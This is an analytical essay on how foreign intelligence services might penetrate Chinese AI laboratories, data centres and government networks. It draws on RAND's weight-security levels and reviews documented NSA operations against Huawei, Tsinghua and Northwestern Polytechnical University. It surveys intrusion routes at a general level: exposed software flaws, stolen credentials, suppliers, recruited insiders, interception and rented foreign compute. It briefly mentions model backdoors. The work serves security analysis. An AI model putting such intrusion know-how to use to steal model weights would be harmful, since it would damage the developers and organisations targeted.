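# Foreign intelligence access to Chinese AI infrastructure and government systems

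## The question and the terms it depends on

China trains and runs its artificial intelligence on computers that belong to AI companies, cloud providers and the state. Foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to want access to those computers and to the government networks around them, but so far such access is more suspected than documented. In April 2026, an anonymous seller was offering files that seemed to come from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. Isaac Yee's CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* reported a mild form of the suspicion from Dakota Cary, who works on China for the security firm SentinelOne. Cary said that plenty of governments would be interested, but that many of them "may already have the data".

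Cary claimed little here. He named no government, he said "may", and he spoke of data, which a government can hold without having accessed the computers it came from. It could have bought the files (Cary also said that other leaks from China had sold very quickly), received them from an ally, or taken them from one of the centre's more than 6,000 clients. His remark also concerned a supercomputing centre, not an AI laboratory. Qualifications like these are soon lost when a claim is repeated. *China’s Tianjin Supercomputing Center hit by ‘unprecedented’ cyber breach* (Tahir, 2026) repeated Cary's remark on 9 April and opened by treating the breach as fact, although CNN had been unable to verify where the files came from.

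### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who suspect that foreign services are "inside" Chinese AI may mean any of three things:

- Foreign services have penetrated some Chinese government networks.
- Foreign services are inside some Chinese computing centres now.
- A foreign service has lasting access to the systems on which China's leading AI laboratories train their models, and to the models' weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever holds the file can run the model.)

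The claim about government networks is the easiest of the three to prove because it concerns the past and covers only some networks, so one well-documented intrusion into one ministry is enough. Such an intrusion would show that a service was able and willing to break into a particular network on a particular date. That is a reason to take the other two claims seriously, but it isn't evidence that any given data centre is compromised today.

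The claim about computing centres is in the present tense, so a breach that the defenders have since closed does not support it. But there are many computing centres. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by a commercial intelligence firm and an American policy organisation, identified 207 AI data centres under Chinese ownership, 106 of them in operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 106 has a 1% chance of having a foreign intelligence service inside it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.99^106, or about 66%. For five leading laboratories, the same calculation gives about 5%. A person could therefore consistently think that foreign services are probably inside some Chinese computing centre and probably not inside any leading laboratory, while holding the same view of the intruders' skill in both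 cases.

The 1% figure is invented, and the real chances are neither equal nor independent. A flaw in software that many centres share could expose dozens of them at once, and a famous laboratory attracts far more effort than a provincial data centre. Still, the answer depends heavily on the word "some".

The claim about the laboratories combines four claims: that the intruder works for a state, that the access lasts, that it extends to the training systems (not, for example, the office email), and that it includes the weights. Good evidence would have to bear on all four. Investigators might recover hidden software from a training cluster and trace it to a particular intelligence service, or someone might leak the service's own files. Even if the claim is true, there may well be no public trace, because the service would want to keep its access and the company would want to protect its reputation.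 The claim is therefore hard to refute, but a lack of public evidence doesn't support it.

Cary also told Yee that Chinese cybersecurity has been poor for a very long time across many industries and organisations. If he is right, all three claims become more likely, but this general weakness would not show which of them is true.

### What the targets are

Company laboratories are the most obvious target. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are among the best known abroad. They hold training code, experiment records and the weights of unreleased models. Nobody needs to steal the weights of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, because anyone can download them.

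A laboratory may well keep its models on machines that another organisation owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from a research group that tracks computing power, notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use. Where that is true in China, an intruder in a laboratory's office network has broken into a different organisation from an intruder in the data centre that trains its models. The office and the data centre may also be far apart. Strider and SCSP describe a national policy, "East Data, West Compute", under which the government wants the largest data centres in energy-rich regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, and encourages developers to move training there. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one large site in the west.

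State supercomputing centres do scientific and engineering calculations for many outside clients. The first opened in Tianjin in 2009, and others operate in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Chinese policy distinguishes three types of computing: general computing on ordinary servers, "intelligent computing" on AI chips, and supercomputing for work such as planetary modelling or genetic analysis. Under these definitions, a breach at a supercomputing centre is not a breach of AI infrastructure, but the categories overlap in practice. Policy documents call for data centres to combine all three types, and Strider and SCSP counted sites that Chinese sources describe as "supercomputing centres" as AI data centres if they met the report's other tests.

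The networks of the armed forces and the ministries also matter for AI, partly because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI from outside suppliers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay that argues for sanctions on Chinese laboratories, cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which found dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Strider and SCSP found that about a tenth of the organisations involved in building China's AI data centres (88 of 856) had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. "Ties" is a loose word, and Strider and SCSP both work on strategic competition with China, so the figure is better read as a count of connections than of military computing sites.

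Some Chinese AI work happens outside China. According to Just Security, Chinese laboratories have rented computing power from clouds in third countries and have physically carried training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. Strider and SCSP list two Chinese-owned AI data centres abroad, one operating in Jakarta and one announced for Pasig in the Philippines. A machine in Jakarta is subject to Indonesian law and depends on local staff and suppliers. A foreign service might reach it with the host government's help, without hacking anything in China.

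### How much of the world's compute China has

Compute means processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an update of 27 October 2026 based on customs records, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and anything rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China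 Have?* includes the compute that Chinese organisations use remotely through the cloud, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide. ChinaTalk calls this an eighth, but it is 14%, and the range it allows (1.8 to 4.8 million) is equivalent to 9% to 24%. A United Nations report of July 2026, which Mint cites, gives China 15% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and the United States 75%.

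Subtracting one of these figures from another would not give a valid estimate of "offshore compute", because the methods differ too much. All of the figures also rest on poor data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A tenth is a reasonable working figure for the chips located in China, and Chinese developers can probably use somewhat more compute than that.

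### Five things an intruder can do

An intruder can enter a system, stay in it, read or copy its contents, alter it, or disable it. News reports tend to call all five a "breach" or "hack". These actions require different permissions and skills, and success at one often does not bring success at the next.

Entering means getting any foothold. The most prized tool for this is a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed, but many intrusions don't need one. The person who claims the Tianjin breach told a researcher that the way in was a compromised VPN domain, part of the remote-access service that staff and clients use to connect from outside, and Cary saw nothing particularly remarkable in how the data was taken out. A foothold's value depends on where it is. Someone who steals one customer's password at a cloud provider can see that customer's jobs, but the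 password gives no view of a leading AI laboratory that uses the same provider.

An intruder who wants to keep access usually needs an implant, which is hidden software or hardware that preserves access after the original way in has closed. Routine maintenance, such as resetting passwords, installing updates or replacing machines, can cut an intruder off, often without administrators knowing that anyone was there. A long stay also gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder.

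An intruder who can read a file must still move it out (exfiltration), which produces traffic that a defender may spot. For model weights, size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which Yee gives as the typical capacity of a high-spec laptop. The Tianjin seller claims to have taken ten thousand times as much over about six months. The main protection for weights is the difficulty of reaching the machines that store them, with an account that has permission to open the file. A stolen archive is also of little use to someone who can't make sense of it. Marc Hofer, a security researcher who looked at the Tianjin samples, thought that probably only state intelligence services could extract something useful from that much material.

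Altering a system is harder still. The intruder needs write access as well as read access, and must understand the system well enough that the change has the intended effect and survives testing. In an AI model, the change might be a backdoor, which here means a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Modifying a stolen copy of a laboratory's weights does not change the original that the laboratory continues to run.

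Disabling a system requires control of something it can't run without, such as its power, its cooling or the software that assigns jobs to chips. To be of military use, the attack also has to work when the attacker chooses, perhaps years after the first entry. States prepare for this by pre-positioning, which means gaining access in peacetime so that they can disrupt a system in a later crisis. Public accusations of pre-positioning are often directed at China. Mint reports that the United States has warned of Chinese malware placed in key infrastructure in several countries, ready for use in a conflict. Disabling a system is also likely to end the attacker's access, because engineers will look for the cause of the failure. An agency that has been secretly reading a laboratory's files, and wants to continue, therefore has a good reason to leave the machines alone.

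So it matters which of the five a piece of evidence supports. The Tianjin account, even if entirely true, covers entering, staying for some months and copying, but not altering or disabling. Someone who argues from such a breach that a foreign power could switch off Chinese AI in a crisis is making two further claims and needs evidence for both.

### Who might be inside

Most of the suspicion falls on the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence (the collection of other countries' communications and data) and for much of the US government's hacking. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) specialises in human sources, such as employees whose passwords can save a service a great deal of technical work. US Cyber Command is a military command whose job includes attacking an enemy's networks in wartime, so pre-positioning and disabling are closer to its mission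 than to the CIA's. The NSA also shares intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership, so access gained by one could benefit all five.

The main body on the Chinese side is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian service that spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. It works alongside the Ministry of Public Security and the PLA's intelligence departments. MSS head Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026, according to Mint, that advances in AI were "directly threatening our political security, system security and ideological security". The MSS is among the bodies best placed to know of a foreign intrusion into a Chinese laboratory, but it is also a party to the dispute. China has long denied accusations of espionage and describes itself as a victim of aggressive American spying, so an MSS accusation against the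 NSA would support China's position whether or not it is true. American officials also have interests when they talk about Chinese hacking or decline to talk about their own.

Candidates besides the United States and its allies include Russia, which has a long border with China, relies on Chinese technology and has good reason to want to know what the PLA can do, however friendly the two governments are. India, Japan, Taiwan and North Korea have motives of their own. This range of candidates complicates attribution, which means judging who carried out an intrusion and with what confidence. Criminals complicate it further because they sell stolen data to whoever pays. If the Tianjin files are genuine and a foreign agency bought them, that agency now holds a Chinese supercomputing centre's data without having taken part in the break-in. A Chinese investigator who later found the files in the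 agency's possession could easily blame it for the intrusion.

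## How a foreign service could get into Chinese AI systems

How far any of these services could get depends partly on how hard it tries. Even the NSA can't give every Chinese data centre the attention it would give the laboratory it most wanted to spy on. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a way of comparing levels of effort. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and leading AI companies, and was written mainly with American laboratories in mind. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The list leaves out sabotage and the theft of code or training data, so it covers only part of what a service might attempt against a Chinese laboratory.

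### Attackers and security levels

RAND classifies operations by the resources behind them, so an agency can appear in more than one category. The lowest three categories cover amateurs, professional hackers looking for easy opportunities, and criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state services, which the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Such an operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

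Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5:

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
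| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight control of who can reach the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

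The layers matter because a state service may know of flaws that the defender doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an even chance of getting through any one layer. It would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account opens all eight, an intruder who steals that account has only one layer to get through.

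In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels summarize expert opinion, not test results.

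### Flaws in internet-facing software

Any organisation that lets staff or customers log in remotely has some machines exposed to the internet, such as VPN gateways and mail servers. A flaw in one may let an attacker run commands on it. Such flaws are common. RAND cites almost 30,000 critical ones reported over about a decade, and attackers are known to have used at least 186 of the flaws discovered in 2022.

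A foreign service often doesn't need a zero-day. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that most major past intrusions came from poor upkeep, such as default passwords and missing multifactor login. He was discussing American exposure to China, but his account of why organisations install fixes slowly applies to data centres anywhere. Some systems can't easily be shut down or restarted, and fixes occasionally crash machines. An operator three weeks into a training run therefore has a reason to wait. In the meantime, attackers can study a newly published fix to work out what the flaw was, then attack whoever hasn't installed it.

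Zero-days in widely used software are hard to find but easy to reuse. Each use risks exposing the flaw, and the service would then lose every other operation that relies on it. A sensible service would therefore save its best zero-days for targets that resist easier methods. If Dakota Cary is right about the general state of Chinese cybersecurity, easier methods would work on many Chinese computing centres. AI tools are also making flaws faster to find, which helps attackers most where fixes arrive slowly.

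At this stage the intruder usually controls one machine at the edge of the network, some distance from any weights. The defender's best response is to expose fewer machines and less software. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Keeping that surface small is much harder for a supercomputing centre with thousands of outside clients, like the one in Tianjin, than for a laboratory that gives access only to its own staff.

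### Stolen credentials and staff phones

An intruder with a working password looks like a member of staff, but can reach only what the password's owner can. The intruder will therefore usually try to move from an ordinary account to an administrator's.

Phones are a good source of credentials because they hold messages, contacts and login codes, and they can also record conversations. RAND gives the example of Triangulation, an operation that put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. A service that can hack the phones of a cybersecurity company's staff can presumably hack those of machine-learning researchers. The MSS alleges that the NSA used staff phones in this way against China's National Time Service Center.

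Hardware security keys, small devices that an employee must have to log in, make a stolen password much less useful. They give less protection once the intruder controls a computer where the employee is already logged in. SL4 also bans personal devices from the area around the machines that store weights.

An employee's account is more useful to an intruder if the laboratory lets staff keep model weights on their own machines. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. If a Chinese laboratory does this, an intruder in its office network might be able to steal the weights without reaching the data centre.

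### Contractors and suppliers

A data centre depends on other companies to install its cooling, maintain its network and supply its software. Some of them have remote access, and others send engineers into the building. An intruder who breaks into a weakly defended supplier can use any access that supplier has to the data centre. Even a supplier with no access may hold network plans or equipment lists that make a later attack easier.

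At SL3, RAND calls for security as good as the laboratory's own across the whole supply chain, including the suppliers of air conditioners. That would be hard to achieve in China, where hundreds of organisations have helped build AI data centres. No operator deals with all of them, but an intruder can look for the weakest supplier at each site. What an intruder can do also depends on the type of supplier. A cooling contractor's account may let an intruder overheat the machines, but it shouldn't give access to any files if the operator has separated the building controls from the computing network.

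AI laboratories around the world build on much of the same open-source code, so a service that tampered with a popular library could reach many Chinese laboratories at once. But it would probably reach American ones too, and one of the many outsiders who read the code might notice the tampering. The NSA therefore has reasons to prefer to compromise a supplier that serves only the target. Tampering with chips carries the same risks.

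### Recruited insiders

An employee can explain what the files mean, which experiments failed and what the laboratory plans to do next. A service can recruit one with money or threats, or have someone it already controls apply for a job. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Insiders matter even more for ideas than for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and identifies 44 ways these could leak. Experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers in every category, including amateurs. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a phone call, and an employee may accidentally give one away at a conference.

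At laboratories that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek, the better target may be what they keep to themselves, such as training methods and the lessons of experiments that never led to a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to reports that DeepSeek came close to leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better algorithms. (The company's published training cost left out its earlier research and experiments, so the true saving was probably smaller.)

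Recruiting someone inside China is dangerous for both the recruiter and the recruit because the MSS watches for such attempts. Protection against recruitment is probably the clearest security advantage Chinese laboratories have over American ones. The advantage shrinks when researchers travel. Lohn describes China's efforts to bring AI researchers home from abroad, and a foreign service could approach them before they return.

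The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the work they need. It slows research, since colleagues solve problems by talking to each other. At the highest levels it could include restricting researchers' travel and communication. Experts disagreed on how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

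### Interception of communications

A service can also tap the cables and network equipment that carry data between sites. If the owner encrypts the traffic properly, as SL2 requires, the service can't read it without a stolen key or a weakness in the encryption. It can still see which sites communicate, when, and how much data they exchange, which might be enough to work out where a laboratory trains its models. A tap alone doesn't give the service control over the machines at either end.

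More exotic methods, such as reconstructing data from the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, usually require someone to get close to the equipment. RAND's experts differed sharply over how feasible these methods are.

China's domestic traffic runs over networks owned by Chinese state companies, so a foreign service would first have to compromise those networks. Traffic between China and a rented data centre in Southeast Asia is easier to reach because part of its path lies outside Chinese control. Lohn says China siphons off data crossing its telecommunications infrastructure, and other states can do the same with theirs. Chinese laboratories that carry training data abroad on physical drives, as Just Security reports, avoid sending it over these networks, but a customs officer or thief could copy any unencrypted drives.

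### Computing rented outside China

Chinese companies rent computing abroad largely because American rules make it hard for them to own the best chips. US guidance of 31 May 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). Renting was a legal alternative, and ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) reports that the United States tolerated it.

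Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, buys Nvidia chips, installs them at sites in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. Alibaba is among the Chinese companies reported to have used it. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports, from the company's accounts, that revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024 and that assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion.

American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips into China, and Singapore's police have their own investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. US officials also allege that a former director, Alice Huang, worked with Chinese intelligence. Infobae reports that Beijing calls this an invention, and Singapore's home ministry says it never investigated her for such links. These allegations concern smuggling and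 Chinese spying, and are not evidence that a Western service has read the files of Megaspeed's customers.

Even so, the case shows how many outsiders can get close to a Chinese company's rented machines. In September 2024 an American export-control official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of *New York Times* reporting. The inspectors worried about Nvidia equipment that was still in its boxes, because someone could have shipped it elsewhere after they left. An American official couldn't simply tour a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An inspection may show what equipment is at a site and who runs it, though it doesn't give anyone a customer's data.

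Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad also have to trust the provider. When Abbugao, Ng and colleagues visited Megaspeed's Singapore office for *Spies and silicon chips*, they found it locked and empty, and neighbours had seen nobody for months. Megaspeed's data centres may well have had competent engineers throughout. But whoever administers the machines can probably read what customers put on them, and a foreign service could recruit that person without entering China. The host government might also use its legal powers to get access. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

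Washington can learn a lot about these arrangements without hacking anyone. A January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list any remote users located in China or with a Chinese parent company. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a further rule in November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres must also check who owns their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a licence. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will rent less computing power abroad, and the US government will know more about what they still rent.

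A careful tenant can limit the damage by keeping unreleased models at home and using foreign machines for work it plans to publish anyway. It could also use confidential computing, in which the processor protects data from the machine's administrators even while a program is using it. RAND's experts strongly favoured this technique, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for routine use with large AI models.

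### What isolation from the internet prevents

Isolation means disconnecting a network from all outside networks, including the internet. A remote intruder can then no longer attack its software directly or log in with a stolen password. An implant already inside loses its usual means of receiving commands and sending out files.

Even when a system is isolated, engineers bring in laptops, suppliers deliver replacement parts, and administrators install updates from portable drives. RAND counts Iran's nuclear programme among the targets that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges although they had no internet connection, and it could damage the centrifuges without further orders from outside. Isolation therefore protects better against copying than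 against sabotage, because only copying requires getting data back out.

Some operators may settle for a narrow connection with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. At ten kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than three years, while copying a few pages describing a new training method would take about a second. Such limits would therefore probably protect weights much better than ideas. RAND's experts disagreed about whether they are practical.

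Training clusters are hard to isolate because so many people need to use them. Researchers start experiments, inspect results and change their code all day, and new data has to come in. When chips fail, the supplier may need to diagnose the fault. The researchers may also be far from the machines, and customers who rent a cluster need remote access to it. A private line from an office in Hangzhou to a cluster in Guizhou would avoid the public internet, but every computer connected to that line would also have to be isolated.

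A released model is also harder to isolate, because it has to be online to answer its users. Even at SL5, RAND exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and says that protecting those weights to the same standard needs more research. A laboratory can more easily isolate part of its work, for example by keeping finished weights on a separate system that researchers can query but not copy from.

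Stronger isolation is also difficult to add later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a first set of requirements for the top security level, concentrating on those that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Chinese data centres that are already running may need expensive rebuilding unless they were designed for this level of isolation.

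### What level Chinese laboratories plausibly meet

Laboratories have good reasons not to disclose their weaknesses, so outsiders mostly have to infer how secure they are. It is very unlikely that any Chinese laboratory has reached SL5. In 2024 RAND thought that level was out of reach for everyone, and two years later the standard for it was still in its first version. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to help American developers reach it, which suggests that he doesn't expect them to do so alone.

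SL4 would also be difficult because it requires audited hardware, special equipment at every point where the weights connect to outside systems, and a security team with the authority to overrule other parts of the company. A laboratory that trains on someone else's machines can't do most of this by itself. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of ordinary good practice, which a well-funded company can afford. A reasonable guess is that the leading Chinese laboratories meet most of SL2 and parts of SL3, and that smaller companies and provincial data centres often fall below that.

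The guess could be too low. RAND expected developers to need help from their national security agencies to reach SL5, and Chinese laboratories may find such help easier to get. The MSS already has a team that helps Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by Infobae, so it might help protect laboratories too. The guess could also be too high, since young companies tend to put research before security. Lohn makes a similar point about American AI developers, many of which are fairly new and have little experience of sophisticated espionage.

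If the guess is roughly right, the leading Chinese laboratories could not reliably keep out even a standard operation by the NSA, let alone a top-priority one. That makes a compromise plausible, but a service still has to choose the target, get in, and keep its access. Public records would be a poor guide to how often this happens. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

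## What is known of foreign hacking of Chinese state systems

The public record of American hacking in China comes mainly from US documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013, and from accusations that Chinese authorities have made, mostly since 2022. The documents are better evidence because NSA staff wrote them for colleagues and had little reason to invent intrusions, although they may have exaggerated their successes. The leaked documents describe nothing later than early 2013. China's accusations cover more recent years, but China is a party to the dispute, and outsiders can check very little of what it claims.

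### The NSA's operation against Huawei

In March 2014 the *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed Shotgiant, an NSA operation against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. According to *Der Spiegel*'s *Targeting Huawei* (2014), the operation began in early 2009, and a special NSA unit got into the company's network. Huawei sent all staff email through a central office in Shenzhen, where the NSA had access, so the agency could read a large share of it, including messages from the chief executive, Ren Zhengfei. It also copied a list of 1,400 customers, training documents for engineers and the source code of some products. In one internal document, the agency complained of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it". *IEEE Spectrum* identifies the special unit as Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking division, which also appears in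 most of China's accusations.

*Latest Leak* (Memmott, 2014) quotes a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted to find links between Huawei and the PLA, and to exploit Huawei's equipment in other countries so that the agency could spy on their networks and, if the president ordered it, attack them. The source code would have helped the NSA exploit the equipment, since a flaw in a product exists in every network that uses it.

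According to *Der Spiegel*, the leaked documents don't indicate whether the NSA found that Huawei's equipment was helping China to spy. The magazine also doesn't say when the access ended. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) notes that the *New York Times* withheld the technical details of the intrusion at the request of the Obama administration, which cited national security. That request is some evidence that the operation was real, since a government would have little reason to protect the methods of an operation that never happened. The NSA's spokeswoman did not deny the story, but she declined to discuss specific operations and said the agency's work focused on national security needs.

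The evidence is thinner for the Chinese state itself than for Huawei, which is a company. *Der Spiegel* lists former president Hu Jintao, the trade ministry, banks and telecoms companies among the NSA's targets, but doesn't say what the agency obtained from any of them. Being listed as a target doesn't show that the NSA got into a ministry's network.

### Spying on Chinese spies

Another leaked document does concern a Chinese state operation. Chinese hackers had stolen data from the United Nations, and NSA staff watched as they collected more. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) quotes a 2011 report on this success: "NSA is able to tap into Chinese SIGINT collection." (SIGINT is signals intelligence.)

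The NSA calls this fourth-party collection, which can involve copying what another intelligence service has stolen, taking over computers it has hacked, or reusing its tools. The NSA could have obtained the stolen files without entering a Chinese government network, by copying them on their way to China or from a server the Chinese hackers were using abroad. Still, the 2011 report is direct evidence that the NSA could defeat the security of a Chinese intelligence operation, whose staff were presumably more careful than those of an ordinary company.

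Fourth-party collection also makes it harder to tell who is getting data from a hacked system. If Russian hackers broke into a Chinese ministry and the NSA copied the stolen files from the hackers, Chinese investigators would find only Russian tools.

### Tsinghua University and the telecoms companies

Snowden made his first claims about China in June 2013, while in Hong Kong. In the South China Morning Post's *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*, he said that the NSA had hacked Chinese mobile phone companies to collect text messages and attacked network backbones at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He also said it had hacked computers at the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, which owned more than 46,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable in the region.

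The most specific details concern Tsinghua University. Lam's *NSA targeted China's Tsinghua University in extensive hacking attacks, says Snowden* reports that the NSA hacked at least 63 of the university's computers and servers on a single day in January 2013. The documents that Snowden showed the newspaper listed internet addresses, the dates of attacks and whether each computer was still under remote monitoring. Snowden argued that the documents proved hacking, because someone could learn the computers' internal addresses only by breaking in or by having physical access. Internal addresses alone are not quite proof, since they sometimes leak by accident, for example in email headers, but such leaks would not explain the attack dates and monitoring status.

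Tsinghua hosts the China Education and Research Network, which was then one of the country's six main internet backbones. VOA reported that the network connected more than 2,000 universities and research institutes. An intruder who controlled equipment on that backbone could have read unencrypted traffic from institutions the NSA had never hacked. The newspaper didn't make clear whether any of the 63 machines gave the NSA that kind of control, or what it took from them. The figure of "millions" of text messages from the phone companies is Snowden's own.

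These claims are weaker evidence than the Huawei story, where *Der Spiegel* quoted an NSA presentation. According to China Digital Times, the newspaper itself described Snowden's documents as unverified, and Snowden said none of them revealed anything about Chinese military systems. Dawn's *NSA hacking on China, alleges Snowden* (2013) reports his estimate that the NSA had 61,000 hacking targets worldwide, including hundreds in Hong Kong and mainland China. If that is right, China was a small part of the total, although the number of targets doesn't measure their importance.

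The Chinese government expressed "grave concern" and took the matter up with Washington, but an unnamed Tsinghua official told a Beijing newspaper that reports of the hack were inaccurate. Luo Ping, a professor of internet security at Tsinghua, told reporters that specialists had known "very early on" that the NSA had entered China's backbone networks. He said he had warned about American attacks on them five or six years earlier, but did not comment on Snowden's specific claims. The Tsinghua official may have believed what he said, but he may also have been protecting the university's reputation, so a Chinese institution's denial is weak evidence that it has not been hacked.

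### Northwestern Polytechnical University

China has published more evidence about this case than about most of the others. In June 2022 the university, a centre of aerospace and defence research in Xi'an, announced that hackers had been sending phishing emails to its staff. In September CVERC and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 blamed TAO. Hong Kong Free Press reported their claims that TAO had taken control of tens of thousands of network devices and stolen more than 140 gigabytes of valuable data "in recent years", which leaves it unclear how much of the data came from the university. Global Times (2022), a state newspaper, listed the stolen material as network equipment settings, network management data and operational data. The list doesn't include aerospace research, but such files would help an intruder stay in a network and move around it.

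Inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), by Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia, is a detailed account in English compiled from Chinese reports. Lau stresses that no independent source has verified them. According to these reports, TAO first used two zero-days to take over servers outside China, then attacked through 54 of these servers and 5 proxies in 17 countries to hide where the attack came from. It redirected university users who visited popular websites to a server that attacked their browsers. It also captured the network administrators' passwords. From there it reached telecoms companies' systems and searched for personal data on key researchers.

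CVERC and 360 gave several reasons for blaming the NSA:

- **Working hours.** They said 98% of the attacks took place between 9am and 4pm US Eastern time, with none at weekends or on Memorial Day, Independence Day or Christmas. Those hours are night-time in Xi'an, when any intruder might prefer to work because few administrators are watching. The American holidays are harder to explain that way, though a careful impostor could observe them.
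- **Language.** The attackers used American English, an American keyboard and English-language software. This would be easy to fake, and plenty of people outside the US government use the same things.
- **An operator's mistake.** Someone ran a tool with the wrong settings, and the error message revealed the name of a directory that the investigators associated with TAO. If they knew the name from leaked NSA files, anyone using those files might have produced the same message.
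- **Tools.** Of 41 tools, 16 matched ones that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked from the NSA, and 23 were about 97% similar. 360 said it had seen TAO use the remaining two elsewhere.
- **Purchases.** The investigators said that a TAO employee had used two cover companies to buy four internet addresses for the operation.

The matching tools are limited evidence against the NSA because anyone could download and use them after the leak. Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) notes that some researchers had doubts because one tool was more than ten years old and had been public for more than five. CVERC and 360 said investigators had found some of the same tools on the university's network before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Proof of that would make the case against the NSA very strong, because few others could have had the tools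 then, but the investigators gave no further details.

CVERC also accused 13 people in the United States and cited more than 60 NSA contracts, according to Times Higher Education. A year later, CVERC said it had identified the attackers, according to SecurityWeek. The NSA did not immediately respond to a request for comment in 2022.

The NSA certainly had a motive, because the US Department of Justice regards the university as a military one heavily involved in military research. The accusation is plausible, and it is probably true if CVERC described the working hours and the early discovery of the tools accurately. But readers have to take CVERC's word for both.

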